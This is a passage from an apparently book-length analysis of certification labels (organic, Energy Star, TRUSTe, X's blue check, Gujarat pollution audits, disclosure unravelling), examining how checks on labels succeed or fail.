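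Defenders of the national standard reply that the organic market would have stayed small under a stricter one. Bread, breakfast cereal and frozen meals need raising agents, thickeners and preservatives, and some of those have no organic version. Defenders see allowing a few such additives as a small compromise for converting more land to organic farming, since organic cereal still has to be made from organic grain, grown without weedkiller. US organic sales did rise, from $3.4 billion in 1997 to $61.9 billion in 2020, according to trade association figures that USDA cites. The department's economists put certified land at about 1.8 million acres in 2000 and 4.9 million in 2021.

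Those figures are consistent with the defence but don't prove it, because nobody knows how the market would have grown under stricter rules. Organic farmland also grew far more slowly than sales, and imports, some of them fraudulent, filled part of the gap. The argument about acreage doesn't support the case for hydroponics either, since hydroponics increases the supply of vegetables but adds hardly any land.

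Allowing a conventional minor ingredient in organic food may help farmers who grow the main ingredient, but it removes the market for anyone trying to supply an organic version of the minor one. For several years, the National List allowed brewers to make organic beer with conventional hops because organic hops were scarce. Organic hop growers petitioned to end the exemption, arguing that brewers had no reason to pay for organic hops while the rules let them use conventional ones. The board agreed, and the exemption ended in January 2013.

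Both companies and the public have influenced the rules. The department's first draft, in 1997, left room for genetic engineering, irradiation and sewage sludge. It drew more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile, and the final rules banned all three. Public pressure worked when the question was vivid and everyone could see it. The later changes came through a spending bill, a voting procedure and a legal reading of the word "soil", which people with money at stake were more likely to follow than the general public.

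The industry wants to reach $100 billion in sales. In *What's holding organic back?*, Crawford (2026) lists obstacles including competition from other claims, such as "regenerative", and questions about the value and integrity of the certification. Judging by the organic record, an inspector who sees only what the applicant chooses to show will miss a patient fraudster, who is caught when somebody compares the applicant's figures with records kept by others. A standard can also change substantially through lawful steps without any change to the seal on the packet.

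## Energy Star: from manufacturers' word to independent tests

Energy Star is a voluntary US label for products that use less energy than standard models and work at least as well. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1992 for computers and monitors, and the Department of Energy joined in 1996. It now covers more than 70 product categories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026).

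Energy use is easier to check than organic farming, because a laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses without visiting the factory or reading the manufacturer's records. Few owners learn this figure themselves, since a household gets one electricity bill for everything it plugs in.

### The manufacturer's word

For most of its first two decades, Energy Star required little proof. A manufacturer signed a partnership agreement, then sent in a form with each product's energy figures. The form was enough for a refrigerator, according to *Energy Star Program* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. A few categories, such as compact fluorescent bulbs, also needed results from an accredited independent laboratory. ACHR News' *Energy Star to require third party testing* explains that EPA had not wanted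 to create a bottleneck that kept efficient products off the market.

Officials relied largely on competitors to catch false claims, since some companies tested each other's products. This sometimes worked. After rivals complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy ordered the company to take the label off some of them by January 2010. The same month, Haier agreed to repair four freezer models for free because a faulty part might have made them use more energy than the company had reported.

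EPA also tested products itself, but not many. According to its *Integrity Report 2007*, it had by then tested 172 models in ten categories. A year later, the programme listed more than 40,000 models.

A false claim could cost taxpayers as well as shoppers. Federal agencies had to buy efficient products, which usually meant ones with the label. Buyers of some labelled products could claim tax credits, and the 2009 economic stimulus set aside nearly $300 million for rebates on Energy Star appliances.

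### Four invented firms and a petrol-powered clock

Between June 2009 and March 2010, GAO investigators posed as manufacturers to see whether the Energy Star programme would catch them, a method others have since used on social platforms' AI labels. They invented four companies, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone number. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. Nobody from the programme called them or visited their addresses, and in two cases nobody looked at the website. The companies could download the label before they had an approved product.

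The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. On paper, each one met the programme's requirements. The programme certified 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. Only four of the 20 were in categories that required verification by an outside body, and the results differed sharply between the two groups:

| | Certified | Rejected | No answer |
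|---|---|---|---|
| No outside verification required (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside verification required (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two rejected products were a fluorescent bulb and a ventilating fan. The investigators claimed that the Home Ventilating Institute, the designated tester, had tested the fan, but officials asked the institute and learned that it had not. The room air cleaner was approved because officials did not make a similar check. Its form lacked a required safety file number, and when officials asked about it, they accepted an emailed assurance that the product met the standard. The picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it.

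Approval could be very fast when no outsider had to confirm a manufacturer's claims. The programme certified a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. It questioned a claim that a dehumidifier was 20 per cent more efficient than any on the list, but accepted the figure after receiving an email that repeated it.

The best-known product was a clock radio called "Black Gold". According to its description, it ran on petrol, and it was 18 inches high, about the size of a small generator. The investigators had submitted it through an automated system that referred an application to a person only if its numbers were unusual. The clock's energy figures were plausible, so officials thought it likely that nobody had read the description.

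Real companies also trusted the programme's list of partners. Two of the invented firms received requests to buy their products, including one for large recurring orders of a power adapter. This was false assurance, because the buyers were relying on checks that hardly existed.

GAO said that its investigation tested how products got the label, and did not examine products already on sale or the checks on them. It therefore showed that a liar could easily get the label, but not how many real manufacturers had lied. Architect Magazine reported that a recent audit had found that 98 per cent of labelled products complied.

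Both findings can be true. Suppose that every honest applicant got the label, that three-quarters of dishonest ones did, as in the covert test, and that 98 per cent of labelled products were sound. Then about 97 per cent of applicants must have been honest, and the checks improved on that share by less than one percentage point. The reliability of such a label depends on the honesty of its applicants, and the label has little protection if dishonest firms start applying in larger numbers.

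### Laboratories, certifiers and products off the shelf

The reform was under way before the covert test's findings came out, although the test gets much of the credit. EPA and the Department of Energy had agreed in September 2009 to require laboratory tests and were finalising their plans when the findings were published, according to GAO's follow-up report, *Energy Star* (2011). The publicity may have sped up the change. Within weeks, the programme stopped approving products automatically and began asking for laboratory reports.

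The full system took effect on 1 January 2011. A manufacturer must now have its product tested in a laboratory that EPA recognises, and an independent certifier reviews the results before the product can carry the label. The laboratory may still belong to the manufacturer. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products* notes that even an unaccredited company laboratory can test products if it joins a scheme in which outsiders witness or supervise the testing.

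Certifiers also have products checked after they go on sale. Each year they send between 5 and 20 per cent of the products they have certified, depending on the category, to a third-party laboratory, according to Energy Star's *Verification Testing of Products*. They must choose at least half of these at random. The rest can include big sellers, models with earlier failures and products that a competitor has asked to have checked. A model that fails loses the label, though its brand owner can dispute the result first.

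Manufacturers pay for these tests, much as organic farms pay their certifiers, which creates a similar conflict of interest. It is less dangerous here because other people can repeat the measurement. The Department of Energy pays for its own tests, aimed at products with a poor record or new technology, and anyone with a laboratory, including a rival manufacturer, can buy the same refrigerator and test it. A certifier who passed bad products would therefore risk exposure.

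The tests do find failures. Certifiers' checks led EPA to disqualify 53 models in 2011 and 87 in 2012, according to its *2011 Achievements in Brief* and *2012 overview of achievements*. In ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013), a heating and cooling trade association says that 97.2 per cent of its products passed in 2012, four percentage points above the programme's average, which puts that average at about 93 per cent. In 2023, 94 per cent of 1,218 models passed, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024).

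So roughly one tested model in sixteen fell short, and the rate had barely changed in a decade. The failure rate for all models on sale may well be lower, because certifiers choose some of the models they test on suspicion. The 98 per cent figure from before the reform is not a fair comparison, because it came from a different audit.

Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74 models that EPA disqualified in 2023. Bulbs had been a problem for years, partly because several brands could sell bulbs from the same factory. From 2013, when a compact fluorescent bulb failed, its brand owner had to pay for tests of other models from that factory and show that quality control there had improved. Energy Star reports that the disqualification rate for these bulbs then fell meaningfully, though LEDs were also replacing them. EPA ended the label for most lighting in December 2024, on the grounds that lighting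 in general had become efficient.

Stricter checks also created problems for manufacturers. Some told GAO in 2011 that they might participate less because of the cost of certification. Many partners said they could not sell in many markets without the label, so the cost of testing could shut them out of those markets. GAO's sample of 23 manufacturers was too small to show how often this happened. Partners also complained that when EPA disqualified a product or raised a requirement, they had no independent body to appeal to short of a court.

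### Buying the star and building to the line

Even when tests are accurate, buyers may not use the results well. A compulsory label on American refrigerators details their running cost, while Energy Star is a mark that a model either has or lacks. *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (Houde, 2014) used data on refrigerator purchases to estimate how much buyers care about each.

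Buyers fell into three groups. Some would pay far more for the star than a certified refrigerator would save them in electricity. Others considered electricity costs but ignored the star, and the rest responded to neither. Houde estimated that buyers' imperfect information cost $12 to $17 per refrigerator sold.

These estimates come from a statistical model of people's choices, so the reasons behind those choices are partly guesswork. Someone who overpays for the star may want to reduce pollution or may take it as a sign of general quality. The published version, *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (2018), concludes that the simple mark has mixed effects. It may help some buyers notice energy use but lead others to skip the more accurate, more complicated figures on the compulsory label.

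Manufacturers can respond to buyers who look only for the star. Suppose a refrigerator must use no more than 400 kilowatt-hours a year to qualify. A company whose design uses 410 has a strong reason to trim it to 400. If the design uses 370, the company has a reason to let it rise to 400 if that makes it cheaper to build, because those buyers won't pay more for the extra saving. Models then cluster at or just below the limit, which economists call bunching. *Bunching with the stars* (2018), a companion paper by Houde, documented this among refrigerators.

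Those refrigerators all qualify for the label, so bunching involves no fraud. But it is a problem for buyers who take the star to mean "among the best" when it means "at least good enough". Bunching also leaves little room for error, because a small variation in the factory can push a model at the limit over it.

In 2011 EPA tried a partial remedy, a "most efficient" award for the best labelled products in certain categories. The award gave companies a reason to exceed the basic requirement, but some partners feared that a second tier would devalue the ordinary label. It also creates a second threshold that companies can design products to just meet.

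The limit products must meet also has to be sensible. In 2007, GAO found that some products had qualified on the energy they used in standby rather than when running, so even a perfectly accurate laboratory test could mislead buyers. In 2010, EPA's inspector general found that the programme had pursued a large number of qualifying products at the expense of efficiency.

A fixed limit also becomes easier to meet as products improve. Under the 2009 agreement, EPA was to review the requirements for home appliances at least every three years, or when about 35 per cent of shipped products qualified.

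### The programme in 2026

Those reviews have stopped. The Congressional Research Service reports that EPA has not updated any requirements since early 2025, when its plans to eliminate Energy Star became public. The programme also lost many long-serving staff that year through buyouts, early retirements and layoffs, according to a comment quoted by Utility Dive.

Congress set aside at least $33 million for Energy Star in the 2026 financial year, and the administration decided to move the programme instead of closing it. EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026), signed on 3 March, makes the Department of Energy the lead agency for ten years, though the agreement is not binding and either side can leave with a year's notice. The two agencies released a transition plan on 28 August and expect to finish the move by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR*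 (2026).

Freedman (2026) reports some optimism about the transition in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*. One supporter pointed to DOE's success with its Better Buildings Initiative, another partnership with business. Manufacturers pay for most of the tests, so testing does not depend entirely on the federal budget. But some of the programme's agreements are with EPA alone, and officials will have to rewrite them.

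For shoppers, the Energy Star label gradually losing meaning may be a bigger risk than a sudden rise in fraud. If the requirements stay where they were in early 2025, more ordinary products will pass honest tests and qualify as technology improves.

Energy Star's history suggests that posing as a dishonest applicant is a good way to test a label's checks. The programme could stop relying on manufacturers' claims because a laboratory can measure the finished product's energy use.

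## Online trust marks sold to their holders: TRUSTe and Twitter's blue check

A website's privacy is harder to measure than a refrigerator's energy use. Someone who types an email address into a web form cannot see whether the site keeps it private or sells it to dozens of advertisers, and when junk mail arrives, the user can seldom tell which site was to blame. How a website treats personal data is therefore a credence quality, and by the end of the 1990s businesses could buy seals certifying good privacy practices.

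### A seal in place of a law

The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which started as a non-profit. Its co-founders included the technology investor Esther Dyson and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. According to Edelman, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was threatening to act on online privacy, and the companies behind TRUSTe preferred private certification to regulation. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules, citing those of TRUSTe and a rival, BBBOnline.

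At first TRUSTe required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy allowed. Later, sites also had to disclose what information they collected and how they used it, and to take part in TRUSTe's "Watchdog" process for complaints. Some of the other requirements repeated duties that sites already had, such as the federal requirement to offer a way to unsubscribe from marketing emails. For evidence, TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves.

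The sites paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year for all this. Edelman points out in a 2006 blog post, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, that a certifier like this earns a fee for each applicant it approves and nothing for one it rejects. Organic farms also pay their certifiers, and websites pay the companies behind the browser padlock, but a government department sets the organic standard, while TRUSTe wrote its own.

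Sites evidently thought TRUSTe's seal was worth the money. eBay put it on the page where new users registered, and Microsoft put it at the top of its index of privacy policies. Any firm can measure what a seal brings in by showing it to some visitors and not to others, and hundreds of firms renewed theirs year after year. TRUSTe's terms and conditions, however, prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

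Enforcement was light. By its own account, TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. Edelman counted 3,416 user complaints after January 2003, and TRUSTe concluded that none required a member to change anything. Many such complaints are groundless, but it is hard to believe that all of these were. Dyson later said that TRUSTe lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had told the FTC in 1999 that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation.

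### Counting the bad sites

Researchers normally can't check whether a seal for a hidden quality goes to the right applicants, because the quality is hidden from them too. Edelman avoided this problem by using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and tested them. The software entered a different email address in each web form, so any junk mail sent to that address must have resulted from that form. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed each one on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

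The sample was about half a million of the web's most popular sites, according to a large American internet provider. These are the results in the published version, with the last two rows calculated from its counts:

| | TRUSTe | BBBOnline |
|---|---|---|
| Certified sites in the sample | 924 | 287 |
| Untrustworthy certified sites | 50 (5.4%) | 3 (1.0%) |
| Untrustworthy share of uncertified sites | 2.5% | 2.5% |
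| Trustworthy sites with the seal, per 10,000 | 17 | 5.5 |
| Untrustworthy sites with the seal, per 10,000 | 38 | 2.3 |

A seal should raise trust only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones, but untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to carry TRUSTe's. A user who knew these figures would have put the odds that a site was trustworthy at 39 to 1 before looking for a seal, and at about 17 to 1 after seeing TRUSTe's. The seal was therefore a small warning sign, although most certified sites were still trustworthy.

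A missing seal, on the other hand, gave users almost no reason to distrust a site. Fewer than two sites in a thousand carried TRUSTe's mark, so the share of trustworthy sites among the rest was practically the same as among all sites.

One objection to the comparison is that TRUSTe's members tended to run complex sites. A site with no forms or downloads has fewer ways to fail, because it cannot send junk mail to a test address or install spyware. Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites that had forms or downloads. TRUSTe's members still did worse, but the estimated difference was smaller and the statistical evidence weaker, so complexity probably explains some of the gap between 5.4 and 2.5 per cent. Members also did worse after he allowed for each site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

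BBBOnline's seal did better. At the general rate, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy, but the tests found three. With numbers this small, the difference was not statistically significant, so the safest reading is only that BBBOnline avoided TRUSTe's problem.

BBBOnline did this while charging similar fees, up to $7,000 a year, so taking money from applicants does not by itself produce a bad seal. The Better Business Bureau, the network of local business associations that ran the program, examined applicants more closely. It had three dozen rules about privacy policies and practices, and an applicant first had to join its local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints.

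These checks were slow. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman looked. It later closed the scheme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. The bureau also ran a reliability seal, which had some 50,000 members, and checked each of them less closely. In a separate analysis, Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal.

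### Why sites kept paying

If everyone had known these rates, users would have ignored TRUSTe's seal and sites would have stopped buying it. Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive because some users learn slowly or never learn, and both explanations fit how people encounter seals. Even at a failure rate of 5.4 per cent, someone who used ten certified sites would probably not have encountered a bad one. Spam from a bad site might not have arrived for weeks, and its recipients had no obvious reason to connect it with the seal.

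Slow learning can keep a seal going only if it starts with a good reputation, so Edelman looked at TRUSTe's old membership lists. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed the later SiteAdvisor tests. The share that failed was 1.8 per cent for the members of January 2000, and 3.4 per cent for those of January 2006. (These lists include more sites than the main comparison, so the percentages do not match.)

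The trend fits the theory, but the evidence has weak points. A group of 28 popular sites would probably contain no bad ones anyway. Edelman also had no record of how sites behaved in 1998, so he assumed that sites that behaved well later had behaved well then.

A seal that was never reliable can stay in business if some users never learn to distrust it. A hypothetical site that pays the full $7,999 annual fee and earns $2 from each registration would recover the fee with 4,000 extra registrations a year, even if every other visitor ignored the seal. A second site that also sold each address to spammers for another $2 would need only 2,000. The seal is worth more to the dishonest site, which leads to adverse selection when the checks are too weak to keep such sites out.

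### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman first published his findings in September 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) replied on its blog the same day. It said 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also said it monitored members after certification, partly by planting email addresses, much as SiteAdvisor did.

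The 12 per cent rejection rate helps TRUSTe's case less than it seems to. Of every 100 applicants, 88 passed, and at Edelman's rate about five of those were untrustworthy. If all 12 rejected sites were also untrustworthy, the total was 17 in 100, nearly seven times the rate among uncertified sites. If TRUSTe rejected trustworthy and untrustworthy sites at the same rate, the total was about five in 100, still twice the rate among uncertified sites. In either case, untrustworthy sites were disproportionately likely to apply. Strict checks could have offset this, but TRUSTe rejected too few applicants.

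TRUSTe had a better argument about what the seal meant. The seal certified that a site followed its own privacy policy and gave users notice and a choice, whereas SiteAdvisor tested for behaviour that annoys or harms people. Maxmoolah, a site that promised free gifts to people who completed a series of offers, had a policy that let it share email addresses. One address given to it received 485 emails in a week. That may have been within the seal's rules, but a user who saw the word "trust" next to a form would hardly have expected it.

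Edelman had named four sites as certified, including Maxmoolah and Direct Revenue, which made advertising software that got onto computers without the owner's consent. TRUSTe replied that those two had left the programme and that a third, FunWebProducts, had never belonged and was on the public list because of a database error. It said the fourth, Webhancer, would have to submit its tracking software to a new certification scheme.

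In an update to his post, Edelman replied that Maxmoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight. At least some of the mistaken listings had lasted 17 months or more, long enough for plenty of people to rely on them. Webhancer still had its seal, so visitors to its site could reasonably assume that TRUSTe had already examined the software.

In a comment under TRUSTe's post, Carolyn Hodge, writing for the organisation, said that Edelman's job was to weed out "the bad guys" and TRUSTe's was to make companies change their practices. A body that works this way has a reason to keep bad companies as members while it tries to improve them. That might do some good over time, but meanwhile those companies can show users a seal.

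### A thousand missing reviews

TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008. In November 2014 the FTC, which had once held it up as an example, accused it of deceiving consumers. TRUSTe said on its website that it reviewed every company with its seal each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit in their privacy policies, in wording TRUSTe had originally given them.

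TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said the missed reviews involved clients with multi-year contracts and that the company had reviewed "the vast majority" of them every other year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*. If so, users got roughly half the checking TRUSTe had promised for those sites. The FTC did not allege that the sites had misused anybody's data in the meantime, and nobody seems to have counted how many sites did.

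The payment was less than $200 per missed review, far below the top annual fee for a seal. In March 2015 the FTC voted five to nil to make its order final. The order bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how and when it certifies companies. Future violations could cost it much more, up to $16,000 each. TRUSTe must also keep detailed records of its children's privacy programme for ten years. The order addresses whether TRUSTe does what it says, but leaves it free to set a low standard and to keep charging the sites it certifies.

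### From identity check to subscription

Twitter's blue check was originally free and served only to show that an account was genuine. If someone looking for a famous singer found ten accounts with the same name, the badge marked the real one. It was no guarantee of anything the singer wrote. Account holders had to provide documents to get it, according to BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation.

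Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and late that year the company began selling the badge as part of a monthly subscription. For several months, bought badges appeared alongside those granted under the old verification process. In April 2023 Twitter began removing the old badges, though it may not have removed all of them. *Scammers with blue checkmarks on Twitter X*, a guide to the badges by the security company Kaspersky, reports that the novelist Stephen King said he had kept his without paying. Twitter changed its name to X that July.

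Fraudsters soon bought badges, posed as well-known companies and stole people's personal information, as Dark Reading's *Brands Beware* describes. The old badge was meant to prevent such impersonation. A real bank gains little from a paid badge because its customers can find it through its own website, but an impostor's fraud may depend on the badge.

The price of a badge is too low to deter a fraudster who needs one convincing account and expects to take thousands of dollars from a single victim. The badge cost €7 a month when Armangau (2025) reported on it for Euronews, and by July 2026 BEUC found subscriptions from $3. The fee does discourage anyone who needs badges in bulk, since 10,000 fake accounts at $3 each would cost $30,000 a month.

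Nobody has published a count like Edelman's for the blue check, so it is unknown how many badge holders are dishonest. BEUC writes that nearly all the accounts promoting dubious investments in a typical X feed have the badge, but it gives no figures. It also says that X's algorithm appears to promote posts from paying accounts. If that is right, users would see more scams with badges than without them even if badge holders were no more dishonest than everybody else, and the promotion may matter more to the victims than the badge does.

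Twitter gave the blue check its reputation and then sold it without changing its appearance. Users who had learned over several years that the badge meant a confirmed identity kept seeing the same badge after its meaning had changed. Something similar happened more slowly to TRUSTe's seal, whose early holders gave it a reputation that later holders could use.

### The case against X

The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 5 December 2025 it fined the company €120 million (Bellissens 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The fine was the first under the act and covered three breaches: X's use of the blue check, its poor public archive of advertisements, and its failure to give researchers access to public data.

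The Commission found that anyone could pay for X's "verified" badge without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, according to a summary by the technology law society SCL, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025). The act does not require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them to mislead people about whether they have, as the Polish telecoms regulator UKE explains in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). X could therefore comply by bringing back identity checks or by no longer suggesting that it had made them.

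X has taken the second route. It had begun showing users a disclaimer before the decision, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk tries to avoid EU wrath* (2025), and its help page said the check means an account has an active subscription and meets X's eligibility requirements. After the decision, X had 60 working days to propose a remedy. It submitted one in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026), and paid the fine the same month. By July it had replaced the word "verified" with "premium", according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

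The new word is accurate, but whether it is enough depends on how many people read it rather than just see a blue tick. BEUC wrote at the end of July that people on X still regularly called the accounts "verified users".

Also in July, the Commission accepted an action plan from X that covers the advertising archive and researchers' access, but not the badge. The plan includes an independent audit. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission on the act, had called the audit measures insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission still approved the plan after adding some clarifications.

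X had meanwhile appealed, asking the EU's General Court in February 2026 to annul the decision. On 24 September the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X, arguing that the Commission was trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission had "a lot of evidence" and would defend the decision in court (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, Associated Press). A ruling for X could remove the penalty, but it would not make the badge better evidence of who is behind an account.

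### What happens when someone else picks the auditor

Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes and having a regulator publish the complaints certifiers receive. Both ideas would leave certifiers dependent on the companies they judge. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives some idea of what would happen without that dependence, which the histories of TRUSTe and X cannot show.

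Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory hires and pays the audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure pollution. Under the rules, auditors needed technical qualifications, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost around 40,000 to carry out properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had never made.

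For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state pollution regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | By the researchers, at random |
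| Payment | By the factory, at a price the two sides agree | From a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Very little oversight | Unannounced, on a random 20 per cent of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat checks. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the factory, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned the top rate and the least accurate quarter earned the bottom rate, so the average payment stayed at 45,000 rupees.

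Under the usual system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, presumably because very low ones would attract more attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent.

Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of the 34 in the second year, and these firms also reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. So the change wasn't only because the new system attracted more honest auditors. The same firms reported more truthfully when the factory no longer chose or paid them and someone might repeat their work.

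Under both systems, factories knew the audit date in advance, so they could have turned on their filters just for that day. Some of the gap between the audits and the surprise checks may therefore reflect temporary clean-ups rather than lies by the auditor. The researchers expected such clean-ups to be, if anything, more common under the new system, because factories there had more to fear from an honest reading. If so, auditors' honesty improved more than the measurements showed.

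Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, the researchers had emissions measured at both groups of factories and found them 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. Better information reduced pollution because the regulator was ready to act on it. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, and they also had the most to lose, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a factory's electricity, for those far over the limit.

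The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the effect, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Testing every combination would have taken 16 groups of about 30 factories each, probably too few to detect differences between them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy payments helped independently of the other changes, but it does not come from random assignment.

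They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still pick their auditors, a firm known for leniency would get more work, and occasional repeat checks might not outweigh that incentive. If the researchers assigned auditors but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, an honest auditor could not afford to take the measurements. With higher pay but no repeat checks, auditors could keep the money and take a bribe as well. A scheme that copies only the cheapest part is therefore unlikely to have the full effect.

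Repeat checks are the easiest part to copy. TRUSTe already planted email addresses, but it was checking on its own customers, whereas in Gujarat a separate body did the second test. Organic certifiers have to make unannounced visits only a quarter as often as Gujarat's second tests, and the certifier that approved the farm makes the visit. Rewards for accuracy are harder to transfer because they need a second measurement that is better than the first. Smoke and spam can be measured that way, but whether a farmer sprayed a field last spring cannot.

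Assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a central pool require an authority that can impose both changes. The audits in Gujarat were compulsory, so a factory that disliked its auditor could not opt out. A website could drop TRUSTe's seal or buy another one, and a certifier that accepted random assignment might lose customers to a competitor that had not. The two changes suit schemes backed by law, such as organic certification, where USDA could in principle collect the fees and assign the certifiers.

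BBBOnline's record suggests that a trust mark sold to its holders can remain reliable if the seller examines applicants properly, though few may then apply. When applicants need little more than a fee, the mark is most valuable to the untrustworthy ones it should exclude.

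## Coffee and small farms: honest producers without the label

Honest websites without BBBOnline's privacy seal probably lost little, because visitors had no reason to expect such a rare mark. A positive label harms honest producers who lack it more when buyers expect to see it. Some can't afford the fee, some have no time to keep the records, and some sell too little to justify either. Customers may then suspect them of hiding something.

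### What buyers should infer from silence

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, show that if sellers can prove their quality at no cost, buyers should assume the worst of any seller who doesn't.

Suppose five growers sell apples that look the same. A box is worth $1, $2, $3, $4 or $5 to buyers, depending on how the grower treated the orchard. Buyers cannot tell the boxes apart, so they pay the average, $3. Now suppose each grower can prove for free what a box is worth. Growers may stay silent, but they cannot lie.

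The grower of the $5 boxes discloses, because proof raises the price from $3 to $5. The other four growers' boxes are worth $2.50 on average, so buyers now offer only $2.50 for an unproven box, and the grower of the $4 boxes discloses too. The remaining three average $2, so the grower of the $3 boxes discloses. The average then falls to $1.50, and the grower of the $2 boxes follows. Only the grower of the $1 boxes is left, so buyers know that an unproven box is worth $1. Economists call this unravelling.

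It depends on buyers following the reasoning to its end. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*. In their laboratory game, one player saw a secret number and could show it to a second player or send nothing. The second player then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the first earned more for a high one.

The informed players disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones, but they withheld more than the theory predicts. Many guessers were not suspicious enough when they received nothing. Players who withheld numbers said they had expected the guessers to be lenient, and on average they were right. The guessers mostly acted on their stated beliefs, so their mistake was misjudging what silence meant.

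This leniency persisted when players did not get repeated feedback on their guesses, and buyers of credence goods rarely get such feedback. A laboratory game is far simpler than a shop, but the result is a reason to doubt that shoppers automatically assume the worst of unlabelled food.

Lenient buyers help honest sellers without a label, but they also help sellers with something to hide. If buyers in the apple example kept paying $2.50 for an unproven box, the growers of the $1 and $2 boxes would stay silent, and buyers would overpay by $1 on average.

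### When proof costs money

Unravelling can stop early if growers must pay for proof. Suppose proof costs $1.20 a box. The grower of the $4 boxes still discloses, because the $2.80 left after paying for proof is more than the $2.50 that buyers would pay for an unproven box. The grower of the $3 boxes would keep only $1.80, less than the $2 that buyers now pay for an unproven box, so unravelling stops there. The table shows what each grower earns per box.

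| True worth of a box | No label exists | Proof is free | Proof costs $1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3.00 | $5.00 | $3.80 |
| $4 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $2.80 |
| $3 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| $2 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $1 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

When proof costs money, a box without proof may be anything from poor to middling, and the grower of the $3 boxes loses $1 on each one. Even the grower of the $4 boxes, who has the label, earns less than before the label existed. Buyers are not cheating anybody, because they pay what each group of boxes is worth on average. The example leaves out that labels can also reward growers for improving their apples.

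If buyers ignored the cost of proof and still assumed the worst about any box without it, they would pay only $1 for an unproven box. The grower of the $3 boxes would then have to buy proof, because keeping $1.80 after paying for it is better than getting $1.

In practice, certification fees often depend little on how much a farm sells, which makes a missing label even harder to interpret. A fee of $1,200 a year is 6 cents a box for a grower who sells 20,000 boxes but $6 a box for one who sells 200. If the smaller grower's apples are worth $5 a box, the label costs more than the crop brings in. The best apples on the market may therefore be among those without a label.

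### Certified coffee sold without the label

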